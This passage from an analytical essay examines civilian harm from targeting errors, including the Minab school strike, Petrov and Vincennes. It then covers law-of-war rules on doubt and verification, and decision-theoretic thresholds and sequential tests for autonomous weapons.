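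The satellite image or the analyst's note would have corrected the entry. A specialist review might have found one of them, but the Pentagon had cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and no such specialist reviewed the site. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites three CNN sources who said that the Pentagon's target-development platform carried repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for the sake of "expediency". This is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's account, in which staff were relying on software that raised no flag. The alerts may have come from a different program, or may have concerned only the age of the data. The public accounts don't establish whether the necessary alert was missing or ignored, which affects the remedy because better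 software is called for only if it was missing.

The missiles seem to have worked. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the UN mission concluded the school building was the intended point of impact. The mission found no evidence of military use of the school. It judged that the failure to update and confirm the intelligence went beyond negligence, and it called the American conduct reckless, according to Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). The US State Department rejects the report.

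According to published accounts, no autonomous weapon took part. People approved the target list, and the missiles flew to the locations people had given them. How much AI contributed is less clear. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the error was probably an ordinary human one and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. The newspaper also reported that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a larger role, in which Claude, built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. By September, Pentagon investigators were listing overreliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence, old images and staff cuts.

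The March and September accounts can both be true if a person made the wrong entry years earlier and the software left less time for anyone to catch it. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Bloomberg reports that vetting work that used to take hours was taking minutes. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that past civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged" and that AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up such errors. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that reviews the intelligence behind a target again and flags inconsistencies.

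### Whether a person supplies the missing context

People who want a human in control of weapons often cite Petrov, who knew something about nuclear strategy that the satellites could not measure. Those who doubt the value of human control cite Vincennes, where the ship's computer had the aircraft's correct altitude but the crew reported the wrong one. Each lesson is true of its own case, but the two contradict each other as general rules, and the details of the cases suggest why neither holds everywhere.

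Petrov and the crew of the Vincennes both interpreted ambiguous data by what they expected an attack to look like. Petrov expected hundreds of missiles, so when he saw five he concluded that the alarm was false. The crew expected a fighter and, when they saw an aircraft leave a military airfield, concluded that it was the fighter. If the United States had launched a small first strike, Petrov's reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real attack. His success depended on his expectation being correct, and by his own estimate he was far from sure that it was.

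The frigate USS Sides was near Vincennes on 3 July 1988 and tracked the same airliner. Fogarty's inquiry recorded that the captain of Sides judged the aircraft to be no threat, while the captain of Vincennes, also trained, reached the opposite conclusion within the same few minutes. Sides was not in the gun battle, and its crew did not have a mistaken military code to account for. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that the error came more from workload and the first piece of evidence than from anything fixed about human judgement.

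In the other cases, too, a human presence helped where the person had information the machine lacked and enough time to use it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado and the operator outside Tehran could have questioned what the machine showed them, but they had about a minute or less and poor contact with anyone who knew more. The Minab planners had far more information within their organisation, but the pace of the campaign left little time to look for it. Petrov had a few minutes, a second sensor that would soon report, and a decision he could revise when it did.

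Replacing the people with software would have prevented some of these errors but not others. The operator who fired at Flight 752 broke a rule against firing without an order from the command centre, and a weapon programmed to follow that rule would not have fired. Software that read the recorded heights directly would not have classified Iran Air 655 as descending, although it might still have attached the stray military code to it. The automatic Patriot fired at a missile that wasn't there without any human mistake about its target. A machine that took its targets from the American database would still have attacked the school.

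When no human can intervene, designers have to build in beforehand the context a person would have supplied. Two of Petrov's reasons could be written as rules. A rule to wait for a second sensor of a different kind is easy to program, but a rule to doubt an attack that makes no military sense works only if the enemy behaves as expected. His third reason was that he did not trust the system, which was reporting the highest possible reliability at the time. A machine can't reproduce that distrust by checking its own confidence score, so somebody has to measure beforehand how reliable that score is.

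## What the law of war requires when there is doubt

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, has rules for attackers who do not know enough about a target. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined it. The United States, Israel and Iran have not, but many of its rules bind them as customary law, which forms when states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it.

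### The rules in order

Under the principle of distinction in Article 48, parties to a war must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank qualifies by its nature. A hotel may qualify by its use while troops are staying there, but not after they leave.

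Under Article 50(1), an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) covers objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. An attacker in doubt must presume that the enemy is not using such an object for military action.

These two articles don't cover every kind of doubt. Article 52(3) applies when the attacker knows that an object is normally civilian and is unsure only about its current use. If a camera cannot tell a combine harvester from a tank, the doubt is about what the object is, and the attacker has to rely on the principle of distinction and the duty to verify instead.

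Article 57(2)(a) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires people who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and to choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. Article 57(2)(b) requires them to call off or suspend an attack once they can see that the target is not a military objective or that the attack would cause excessive civilian harm. Article 51(5)(b) sets out the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

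Lawyers agree that most of these duties are customary law, but they dispute some. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013), a defence of autonomous weapons written at the US Naval War College, describes the doubt rule for persons as generally accepted custom but reports disagreement about the rule for objects.

| Duty | Article | Does it bind states outside the Protocol? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only combatants and military objectives | 48 | Yes |
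| Treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt | 50(1) | Yes, according to most lawyers |
| Presume that a normally civilian object is not in military use | 52(3) | Disputed |
| Do everything feasible to verify the target | 57(2)(a) | Yes |
| Cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful | 57(2)(b) | Yes |
| Refrain from attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm | 51(5)(b) | Yes |

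Even the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes the general duty cautiously, as an assessment of whether there are enough indicators to justify an attack. It attributes the presumption of civilian status to the Protocol.

### Reasonable judgement without certainty

None of these rules requires certainty. Charles Trumbull, a law professor and former adviser to the US State Department, explains in *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Articles of War, 2025) that attackers must make reasonable assessments in good faith, based on the information they have or reasonably should have. Lawyers therefore judge an attack by what the attacker could expect beforehand. In an example from Schmitt and Thurnher, an attacker reasonably expects a strike to kill five civilians but it kills fifteen, and the legal question is whether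 five deaths would have been excessive.

The phrase "reasonably should have" matters when data are out of date, because the doubt rule protects people only if somebody has a doubt, and an old database entry may not raise any. In a case like the Minab school, the legal test is whether checking the entry was feasible, and it is hard to argue that it wasn't when a commercial satellite image showed a playground.

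"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of a commander who could send a surveillance drone to narrow down the enemy's location before launching an autonomous weapon. The commander should send the drone if it would noticeably improve identification, unless the risk of losing it outweighs the benefit or another mission needs it more. They also argue that where civilians may be present, an autonomous weapon must use every sensor that would help it recognise them. It would be unlawful to launch an anti-aircraft weapon with those sensors switched off where airliners might be flying.

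Jamming reduces what an attacker can feasibly check, but it also increases doubt about the target, so an attacker can't cite a jammed sensor as a reason to require less evidence. An attacker also can't escape a duty by choosing a weapon that makes it impossible to fulfil. The ICRC argues that the law may require the attacker to choose a weapon that lets a person intervene before the strike, if using one is feasible. Schmitt and Thurnher similarly consider an autonomous weapon unlawful if a human-controlled one would cause less civilian harm without lowering the chance of success or significantly endangering its operator.

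### How much doubt is too much

Schmitt and Thurnher argue that the doubt rule applies only when the doubt would make a reasonable attacker in similar circumstances hesitate. They reject the literal reading, which forbids an attack whenever any doubt remains, and under which armies could hardly fight. A reasonable attacker may consider the danger to friendly forces, the military value of the target and the likelihood of a later opportunity. For an autonomous weapon, Schmitt and Thurnher ask whether a reasonable human with all the information available to the system would attack. They accept more doubt on a "hot" battlefield than in a quiet area.

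One objection to this test is that it lets a target's value influence the decision about its status, even though a bus doesn't become more military because destroying it would be more useful. Schmitt and Thurnher could reply that the target's value changes only how much risk of error is acceptable. That is a fair answer, but it means the same evidence can justify an attack on one day and not on another.

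The test also doesn't assess the quality of the sensors. A weapon with poor sensors could pass, because a human who saw only the same blurred image might attack too. The duty to verify therefore has to cover sensor quality. Schmitt and Thurnher cite a view that an autonomous weapon's sensors and targeting software must be at least "comparable" to those of manned or remotely piloted aircraft.

### The US manual before and after 2023

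When the Pentagon first published its *Law of War Manual* in 2015, it denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. It argued that a presumption might require more certainty than is realistic in war, and might encourage defenders to neglect their duty to keep military objectives away from civilians. Academics and politicians criticised the passage severely, and in March 2022 the department's general counsel, Caroline Krass, promised Congress a review.

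*The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), a note in the American Journal of International Law, describes the manual's July 2023 revision. Commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. But the manual still lets commanders attack "even if they have some doubt", as long as they decide in good faith, take feasible precautions and meet their other duties to reduce the risk to civilians.

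Good faith means an honest belief that the target is a military objective. The manual sets no fixed standard of proof. What is reasonable depends on the time and resources available, the danger a mistake would pose to civilians, the danger to friendly forces and the expected military advantage. Speculation is not enough, so commanders may not classify a man as a target merely because he is of military age.

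Military lawyers objected to the change. *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status*, published on the West Point website Articles of War, said that doubt almost always exists in targeting and that legal advisers could not tell commanders how much certainty would overcome the presumption. All the military practitioners the writer had spoken to disliked the change. *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer* (2023), by Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts on the same website, said the change reversed the Pentagon's longstanding view that a presumption was neither legally required nor operationally advisable.

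The complaint about the missing standard applies less to human commanders than to machines, because commanders can weigh evidence without attaching a number to it, and the manual deliberately leaves them room to do so. Software needs an exact rule for when to attack, and a designer or commander must choose that rule. The presumption itself is easier to program, because it protects by default any object about which the system has no information.

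The Pentagon does not seem to have revised these passages since 2023, but it has cut the staff who helped commanders apply them. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the department also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ended the civilian-protection programme against senior officers' advice, according to *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026), though the department may partly restore it. The cuts matter because the manual's precautions, such as reviewing approved targets at reasonable intervals, depend on people and records.

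### Autonomy moves the last judgement earlier

The law places all of these duties on people. The ICRC accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks, but holds that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that decision. A pilot who drops a guided bomb on a chosen building knows the target and roughly when the bomb will hit, but the user of an autonomous weapon usually doesn't know which object will trigger a strike, or exactly where or when it will happen.

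Trumbull points out that an autonomous loitering munition, which circles an area until it finds a target, may strike hours or days after activation. He imagines a weapon that searches 100 square miles for enemy tanks over 24 hours. There are probably no civilians near a tank in an open field where fighting is under way, but a strike on the same tank driving through a town could kill many. A commander who doesn't know where the strike will happen will struggle to judge whether the civilian harm would be excessive.

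The bus in the ICRC's example, which returns to civilian use after carrying soldiers, is a harder case than the tank, which remains a military objective throughout. Suppose a commander learns at eight in the morning that the enemy is moving troops in buses of a particular model, and activates a weapon that searches for that model. The buses are military objectives at that moment because the enemy is using them to move troops. At ten the soldiers get out, and one driver picks up families leaving the area. At eleven the weapon finds this bus, which has the same shape and heat signature as before.

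The bus is now a civilian object, and its passengers are civilians. Anyone who saw it would at least have grounds for doubt and would have to presume that it was back in civilian use. The duty to cancel an attack applies once it "becomes apparent" that a target is not a military objective, but this cannot become apparent if nobody is watching and the sensors cannot tell soldiers from families. The only decision left to judge under the law is then the one made at eight, including whether the commander should have foreseen that the buses would return to civilian use or that the weapon would meet others like them.

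### Whether a commander can judge the whole operation in advance

Schmitt and Thurnher argue that a commander can comply with the law by judging the operation when the weapon is activated. In their account people, not the machine, make the legal judgements, both when they program the weapon and when they send it into battle. They set limits on doubt and civilian harm, and the weapon breaks off or requests guidance when its sensor data exceed those limits. The limits resemble rules of engagement, the orders that tell soldiers when they may fire. A court would ask whether the commander's decision to use the weapon was reasonable.

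Schmitt and Thurnher concede that the longer it has been since a person last programmed the weapon, the greater the risk of results the commander did not expect, and the less reasonable it generally becomes to use it. For example, the weapon's settings may rely on a study of when civilians usually move through an area, and people's habits change. They add that under water or under heavy jamming, the launch will probably be the last opportunity for human judgement, and commanders should recognise this beforehand.

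Trumbull also thinks that commanders can comply in advance by limiting where and for how long a weapon operates. He notes that circumstances can also change while any long-range weapon is in flight. This comparison is only partly convincing, because a cruise missile flies to a place that somebody chose, and the main uncertainty is who will be there when it arrives, whereas an autonomous weapon may attack anything in its search area that matches its target profile.

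Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, has argued that some judgements can't be made in advance by setting limits. *Losing Humanity*, its 2012 report, as quoted by Schmitt and Thurnher, held that proportionality "requires more than a balancing of quantitative data" and depends on human psychological processes that nobody could program. If that is right, a person has to judge the actual circumstances of the attack. In January 2026 Human Rights Watch asked states to prohibit systems that inherently lack meaningful human control, but it didn't specify when that control must be exercised.

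The ICRC takes a middle position. It agrees that people must make their legal assessment before activation, because an autonomous weapon by definition then selects its targets without them. It therefore treats each strike as an attack that began at activation, and compares this to laying a mine. But it requires commanders to ensure that every possible strike will be lawful, whatever triggers it, throughout the area and period of operation, and to allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes.

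The ICRC also insists that advance instructions are not sufficient precautions by themselves, because the duty to cancel an attack continues while it is under way. It wants people to be able to monitor a weapon and switch it off in time. If a weapon's design rules this out, the ICRC wants the weapon to have a mechanism that destroys or neutralises it, and a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its military purpose.

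Both sides would probably accept a short search for warships in waters without civilian traffic, and reject the search for buses. They differ on cases in between, where Schmitt and Thurnher would allow a reasonable risk of error. Taken literally, the ICRC's demand that every possible strike comply with the law would rule out almost any weapon, although its reference to foreseeable changes brings it closer to a test of reasonableness. Schmitt and Thurnher's account is weakest on the duty to cancel, because a weapon that has lost its link can break off an attack only for reasons that somebody programmed and its sensors can detect. Judging an attack in advance is therefore defensible when the facts that make it lawful will not change, or when the weapon can reliably detect a change in them.

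### Surrender and injury

Soldiers who surrender, or who are too badly wounded to defend themselves, are *hors de combat* (out of the fight), and nobody may attack them. Article 41 of the Protocol protects anyone whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as *hors de combat*. The doubt rule doesn't settle these cases because it concerns whether someone is a civilian, and these soldiers are not.

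Even people can find it difficult to recognise surrender. The ICRC notes that the law prescribes no single signal for it. Some states, including France and Belgium, regard a white flag as a sign of surrender, while others, including the United States and Canada, regard it as a request to talk. A sensor may mistake a soldier laying down a rifle for one preparing to fire it. A wounded soldier may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently in pain or move towards the enemy to get medical help.

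Schmitt and Thurnher argue that the law can't hold autonomous weapons to a stricter standard than human-operated ones, and that pilots already fire missiles at aircraft too far away to see. This argument is reasonable for air combat but weaker on the ground at close range, where a human soldier could see raised hands. Their better argument is that an unmanned weapon has no life of its own to protect, so its designers could make it wait until someone fires at it. Such a weapon would spare an unconscious soldier and many who were surrendering, but it would still have to detect when someone who had just fired dropped the rifle.

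A commander can't make this judgement at activation, because someone the commander has never seen may surrender hours later, within seconds of being attacked. Whether a person may lawfully be attacked can change, and sensors may miss the change. The ICRC, which has the stronger case here, finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of violating the law of war. Using weapons that cannot recognise surrender, especially in swarms, might even breach the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors.

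Human Rights Watch, like the ICRC, wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. A ban would remove much of the danger but not all of it, because weapons that target tanks and warships can still harm their crews. The crew of a damaged tank may be wounded or trying to surrender while the tank still matches the weapon's target profile. Supervision would help if the operator could see the situation clearly and had enough time to act. Without a link to an operator, the weapon would have to detect the surrender on its own.

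### From legal duties to design requirements

The Protocol's rules on attack were written for commanders, so a state that wants to hold designers to them must turn them into technical requirements. *Autonomy and uncertainty* (2016), a book chapter on the legal regulation of risk, warns that otherwise a lawyer's opinion can only begin "If what the programmers and engineers claim is true". The requirements below draw on the ICRC's proposals, the precautions listed in the US manual and the cases above.

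| Legal duty | Requirement for the system |
|---|---|
| Distinction | The target profile covers only objects whose military status will remain stable during the operation, such as warships and military radars. |
| Doubt rule | The system treats an object as protected until it has positive evidence otherwise. Missing or expired data never count as evidence of hostility. |
| Verification | Before attacking, the system confirms that the sensors it needs are working, checks the location against a current no-strike list, and confirms that the object is the intended target. |
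| Cancelling or suspending | The system repeats these checks until the last moment at which it can break off, and breaks off if any check fails. |
| Proportionality | The system attacks only within the area, period and limit on civilian harm that a commander has approved for the operation. |
| Protection of people *hors de combat* | The system does not target people unless tests show that it reliably recognises surrender and incapacity. It breaks off an attack on a crewed vehicle if it detects signs of surrender. |

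Proportionality is the hardest of these duties to put into software. American forces already estimate civilian harm from a weapon's precision and blast, the nearby buildings and the probable number of people inside. Schmitt and Thurnher see no obstacle to programming a similar calculation, but it covers only the expected harm. Someone still has to decide how much harm the military advantage could justify, and that advantage changes. In their example, destroying a command post gives a greater advantage early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat. A designer can therefore be required to set a time when the commander's approval expires and the weapon may no longer attack.

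## Setting the threshold for acting, waiting or holding fire

A weapon can follow a rule to attack when the probability that a target is real exceeds a set threshold. In decision theory, that threshold depends on how much harm would come from attacking a false target and how much from failing to attack a real one.

### The basic rule

Suppose a weapon has found an object that is a true target with probability *p*. A wrongful strike costs *C*, a missed target costs *M*, and correct decisions cost nothing. Striking then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, because it does harm only if the object is not a target. Holding has an expected cost of *pM*. Striking is the better choice only if (1 − *p*)*C* is less than *pM*, which rearranges to

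*p* > *C* / (*C* + *M*)

The threshold for *p* is 50% if a wrongful strike is as bad as a missed target, and 99% if it is 99 times as bad. Only this ratio matters, so nobody has to measure either mistake in money or lives.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general version of this rule and points out that it can be right to act against the more probable answer. A bank may refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, and a weapon may have to hold fire on an object that is probably a tank. Standard learning methods minimize the total number of errors, which for two classes means a threshold of 50%. A weapon that attacks whatever such a classifier labels "target" therefore operates as if a wrongful strike were no worse than a missed one, even if nobody intended that.

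Elkan also warns against measuring losses and gains from different starting points. A designer might enter a missed tank as a loss of 1 and a destroyed tank as a gain of 1, which counts the same advantage twice. With *C* at 99, this mistake lowers the threshold from 99% to 98% and doubles the accepted risk of error. *C* can also vary. It is higher where a misidentified vehicle is likely to be full of people, so the threshold should be higher there too.

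An attack has to satisfy both the formula and the law. If *M* is large enough, the formula permits a strike on an object that is probably a school bus, which the doubt rule forbids. The formula also depends on an accurate *p*, but a classifier's stated confidence may be far too high.

*Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019), a legal paper, uses a similar formula. It compares the value of an attack's intended effect, multiplied by the probability of achieving it, with the value of the unintended harm, multiplied by the probability of causing it. If a strike is equally likely to destroy the object whether it is military or civilian, and destroying a real target is certain to have the intended effect, this comparison reduces to the rule above. If destroying the target has only a 50% chance of achieving that effect, *M* is halved, and a 99% threshold rises to 99.5%.

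Schmitt and Schauss offer their formula as a way of thinking about doubt. They insist that nobody should apply it mechanically, because commanders cannot calculate these values precisely. A weapon that has lost its link can only apply a threshold mechanically, so people have to think through the doubt before launch.

### How the base rate changes what a detection means

The probability *p* depends on both the sensors and what is in the area. On Articles of War, Trumbull describes a hypothetical drone that circles an area and dives into any enemy armoured vehicle it finds. In tests it identifies 99% of armoured vehicles but also mistakes 10% of school buses for them. The reliability of its detections depends on how many buses it would meet, which Trumbull doesn't say.

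If the drone meets one armoured vehicle for every nine buses, then among 1,000 vehicles it flags 99 of the 100 armoured vehicles and 90 of the 900 buses, so 52% of its flags are right. If only one vehicle in a hundred is armoured, it flags about 10 armoured vehicles and 99 buses, and 9% of its flags are right. The table also shows how rarely the drone would have to mistake a bus for an armoured vehicle for 99% of its flags to be right.

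| Armoured vehicles to buses | Share of flags that are right | Error rate on buses needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 99% | 10% |
| 1 to 1 | 91% | 1% |
| 1 to 9 | 52% | 0.11% |
| 1 to 99 | 9% | 0.01% |

With its current sensors, the drone's flags are right 99% of the time only where there are at least ten armoured vehicles for every bus. Trumbull suggests flying it at night and programming it to stay at least 500 feet (about 150 m) from schools. These limits work mainly by changing the base rate, because most school buses are parked at schools at night and the exclusion zones keep the drone away from them. In the example with 900 buses, reaching the ten-to-one ratio would mean keeping 890 of them out of the drone's search, assuming that no armoured vehicles are parked near schools. If the limits removed only 800, a flag would be right 91% of the time.

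Flying at night also lowers *C*, because a parked bus is probably empty and hitting it by mistake would do less harm. An empty school bus is still a civilian object, though. Trumbull's third suggestion, a smaller munition for use in towns, protects bystanders when the drone has found a real target, but it doesn't change the base rate or the chance of hitting a bus.

These limits also depend on assumptions that may be wrong. Drivers may take their buses home, or a town may use them to evacuate people at night. If the tests took place by day, the error rate may exceed 10% in the dark. The calculation also leaves out all other civilian vehicles that the drone might mistake for armoured ones.

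The base rate can also fall during a mission. Suppose several of these drones search an area with ten armoured vehicles and one bus. The first flag has a 99% chance of being right, but once nine armoured vehicles have been destroyed or have left, the chance falls to 91%. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a study by the American research organisation CNA, lists a mission's duration and geographic extent among 13 categories of risk, because either can invalidate the assessment made beforehand.

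The base rate matters more when no operator can intervene. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) sets out the possible errors of a weapon that either a person or a machine can stop. Such a weapon harms a protected object only if both fail to recognise it. In the one-to-nine example, 52% of strikes would hit armoured vehicles without an operator. That share would rise to 92% with an operator who caught nine out of ten wrongly flagged buses and never rejected a real target.

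A classifier's score also depends on the base rate of targets in its training data. Elkan derives a correction, which multiplies the odds given by the score by the odds of a target in the new area, then divides by the odds of a target in the training data. If half the training images showed targets, a score of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. Where only one object in a hundred is a target, the odds fall to 19 to 99, or 16%. The correction is valid only if targets and civilian vehicles look as they did in training, so it cannot account for fog or for a vehicle the classifier has never seen.

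### The value of another look

A system can often wait and look again, but the new information is useful only if it could change the decision. Suppose Trumbull's drone has a 99% threshold, so that *C* is 99 times *M*, and each look is independent of the others.

If *p* is 95%, the drone should hold, with an expected loss of 0.95*M*. If it looks again and flags the vehicle, *p* rises to 99.5% and it can strike; otherwise it holds. The second look reduces the expected loss from its mistakes by about 0.45*M*, to about 0.50*M*. The drone should take it if the expected loss from the delay is smaller than that reduction, counting the chance that the target escapes or the drone is lost.

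If *p* is 50%, one more flag raises it only to 91%, so the drone would hold fire whatever a single look showed, and that look has no value on its own. Three flags in a row would raise *p* to 99.9%, but software that plans only one look ahead would not account for the value of repeated looks.

Even at 99.5% certainty, which is above the threshold, another look is worth about 0.44*M* because it would catch most of the remaining errors. A weapon should therefore require more certainty than the basic rule does when waiting would do little harm. Just Security's *"Reasonable Certainty" vs "Near Certainty" in Military Targeting* similarly argues that the law requires more certainty of attackers who have time, good intelligence, several chances to strike and no threat to their own forces.

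The harm from waiting is hard to estimate. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) calculates when a robot should act and when it should defer to a fallback. When the penalty for an error was low relative to the penalty for deferring, the best setting let the robot act on every prediction. When the error penalty was 20 times the deferral penalty, the robot often deferred. The user has to supply both penalties, and the model does not account for failure of the fallback. For a drone waiting over a defended area, such a failure may be the main risk.

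### When to stop looking

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, gave a rule for stopping. After each observation, the test updates the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable all the observations so far would be if the object were a target than if it were not. Above an upper bound the test decides "target", below a lower bound it decides "not a target", and in between it takes another observation. Reinhard and Zoubir (2026), in *(Sequential) Joint Detection and Estimation*, give Wald's approximate bounds:

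upper bound = (1 − *b*) / *a*

lower bound = *b* / (1 − *a*)

Here *a* is the permitted rate of mistaking a non-target for a target, and *b* is the permitted rate of missing a target. If a designer allows 0.1% for the first error and 5% for the second, the bounds are 950 and about 0.05.

Each flag from Trumbull's drone multiplies the ratio by 9.9 (99% divided by 10%), and each look without a flag multiplies it by about 0.011 (1% divided by 90%). Three flags in a row bring the ratio to 970, and the test returns "target". If the first look produces no flag, the ratio drops to 0.011, and the test returns "not a target". If the drone flags the vehicle on the first look but not on the second, the ratio is 0.11 and the drone keeps looking.

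Such tests can need up to 50% fewer observations on average than a fixed-length test with similar error rates, according to Reinhard and Zoubir. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, a result that *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) restates.

Wald's bounds control error rates without using the base rate, so they do not guarantee that *p* exceeds the threshold. If one vehicle in a hundred is armoured, three flags give a probability of only 91%. To reach 99% at that base rate, a designer would have to raise the upper bound from 950 to about 9,800.

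Wald's test also has no time limit, but a drone can observe only as long as its battery lasts. Reinhard and Zoubir describe a version for a limited number of observations, in which the system compares the loss from stopping with the expected loss from observing once more. After the last observation, the system can only strike or hold fire, and the basic threshold applies, so a low battery is no reason to accept weaker evidence.

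A more general model, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), also covers movement and long-term consequences. The system cannot observe the true state, so it assigns a probability to each possible state. It updates these probabilities after every action and observation, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) uses a standard teaching example in which an agent faces two doors with a tiger behind one of them. Opening a door at random has an expected reward of −45, so the agent should listen first.

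Most real problems are too complex to solve exactly. Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026) explain in *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* that the number of possible histories of actions and observations grows exponentially with the number of steps. With three actions and ten possible observations, ten steps produce about 590 trillion histories. Practical planners therefore approximate, and a planner with little computing time may misjudge the value of another observation.

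### When repeated looks are not independent

The calculations above assume that each look gives the drone an independent chance to correct a mistake. Whether that is true depends on why it flags 10% of buses. If random noise causes the errors, only one bus in a thousand will be flagged three times in a row. But if one bus in ten has a shape that always confuses the classifier, it will flag those buses every time, and three flags provide no more evidence than one. If there is one armoured vehicle for every nine buses, the probability that a vehicle flagged three times is armoured is 99% in the first case and 52% in the second.

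Even a small number of persistent errors limits how certain the drone can become. If 2% of buses always look armoured to it, then in the same area no number of flags can raise the probability that a vehicle is armoured above about 85%.

In *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection*, Velez, Hemann and colleagues (2014) studied when a robot searching a building for doors and signs should move to get a better view before deciding what it had seen. They expected a stationary robot facing an unchanging scene to learn nothing new after a few images. Their planner learned how errors at nearby viewpoints were related, then compared the extra travel to a better viewpoint with the expected loss from a wrong decision. It detected objects considerably better than alternative methods, in simulation and on a real robot.

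Independence also matters when planning Wald's test. Akofor notes in *On the Sequential Test and Distributed Detection* (2026) that engineers usually estimate how many looks the test will need with formulas that Wald derived for independent observations, or with generalisations of them. A cautious designer can count repeated detections by one sensor from one position as a single detection, and add weight for a detection from a different viewpoint or type of sensor only to the extent that tests show its errors are independent.

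### When nobody knows the base rate

In war, estimates of how many vehicles are military may be little better than guesses. One common shortcut is to assume that targets and non-targets are equally likely, as Reinhard and Zoubir suggest for cases where the probabilities are unknown. This assumption is dangerous in a weapon. For Trumbull's drone, it gives a 91% chance that the vehicle is military, when the true figure might be 9%.

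It is better to use a range. If planners believe that the ratio of armoured vehicles to buses is between one to one and one to 99, a flag has a 9% to 91% chance of being right. That whole range is below the 99% threshold, so the drone should hold fire. If part of the range is above the threshold, the drone should still hold fire or look again, because only the higher estimates would justify a strike. Under this rule, the drone will fail to strike some real targets, and civilians are protected only if the true base rate is within the planners' range.

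Another approach, named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, sets a maximum rate of false alarms and then minimizes missed targets within that limit. It doesn't require a base rate, which makes it attractive for a specification. But it limits the share of buses that the weapon attacks, not the number, so a weapon that wrongly attacks 0.1% of buses will attack about ten if it encounters 10,000.

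Under a worst-case rule, a weapon chooses the action whose highest possible expected loss is smallest. If *p* could be anything from 0 to 1, the weapon will never fire when *C* is larger than *M*, and will fire at everything it can't identify when *M* is larger. The rule is therefore useful only when somebody has used evidence to narrow the range of *p*.

Reviewers need more than an accuracy figure from one test population. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluations should measure forecast quality across thresholds and base rates. They found that papers at major machine-learning conferences mostly relied on fixed thresholds or similar measures. A reviewer can ask for the expected number of wrongful strikes at every plausible base rate, and for the point at which the weapon should no longer fly.

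### Defence against an incoming missile

If a ship's gun doesn't fire at a real missile, the crew may die, so *M* may be larger than *C*. If the object is either a missile or a false radar return, a mistaken shot wastes ammunition and may endanger whatever lies beyond. If that harm is 1/99 of the harm from a missile strike, the threshold is 1%, and the gun should fire at almost anything that behaves like a missile.

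The threshold for firing is much higher if the object might be an airliner. USS Stark lost 37 sailors after its crew held fire, and USS Vincennes killed 290 people when its crew mistook an airliner for an attacker. If these deaths were the only harms and every life counted equally, firing would be justified only when the probability of an attack was above 290 / (290 + 37), or 89%. Nobody on either ship could have known these numbers in advance, and a missile can kill far more than 37 sailors. But the comparison shows that even in self-defence the threshold depends on what else the object could be, so an automatic mode that is reasonable on the open sea can be reckless near an airport.

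Waiting is also riskier in defence, because every second spent on another look leaves less time to intercept the missile, and eventually a correct identification comes too late. Any estimate of what another look is worth therefore has to include the falling chance of a successful interception.

The law makes some allowance for the need to protect troops. Schmitt and Schauss cite British and French statements that the presumption of civilian status does not override a commander's duty to protect them. Adil Haque, a legal scholar whose work they discuss, asks for more certainty than they do, because he considers mistakenly killing an innocent person worse than mistakenly sparing a dangerous one who may then kill. In his example, soldiers see three armed men. If the men pose no immediate threat, the soldiers need the most certainty before attacking. They need less if the men seem about to attack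 a similar number of people, and least if many more lives are at risk.

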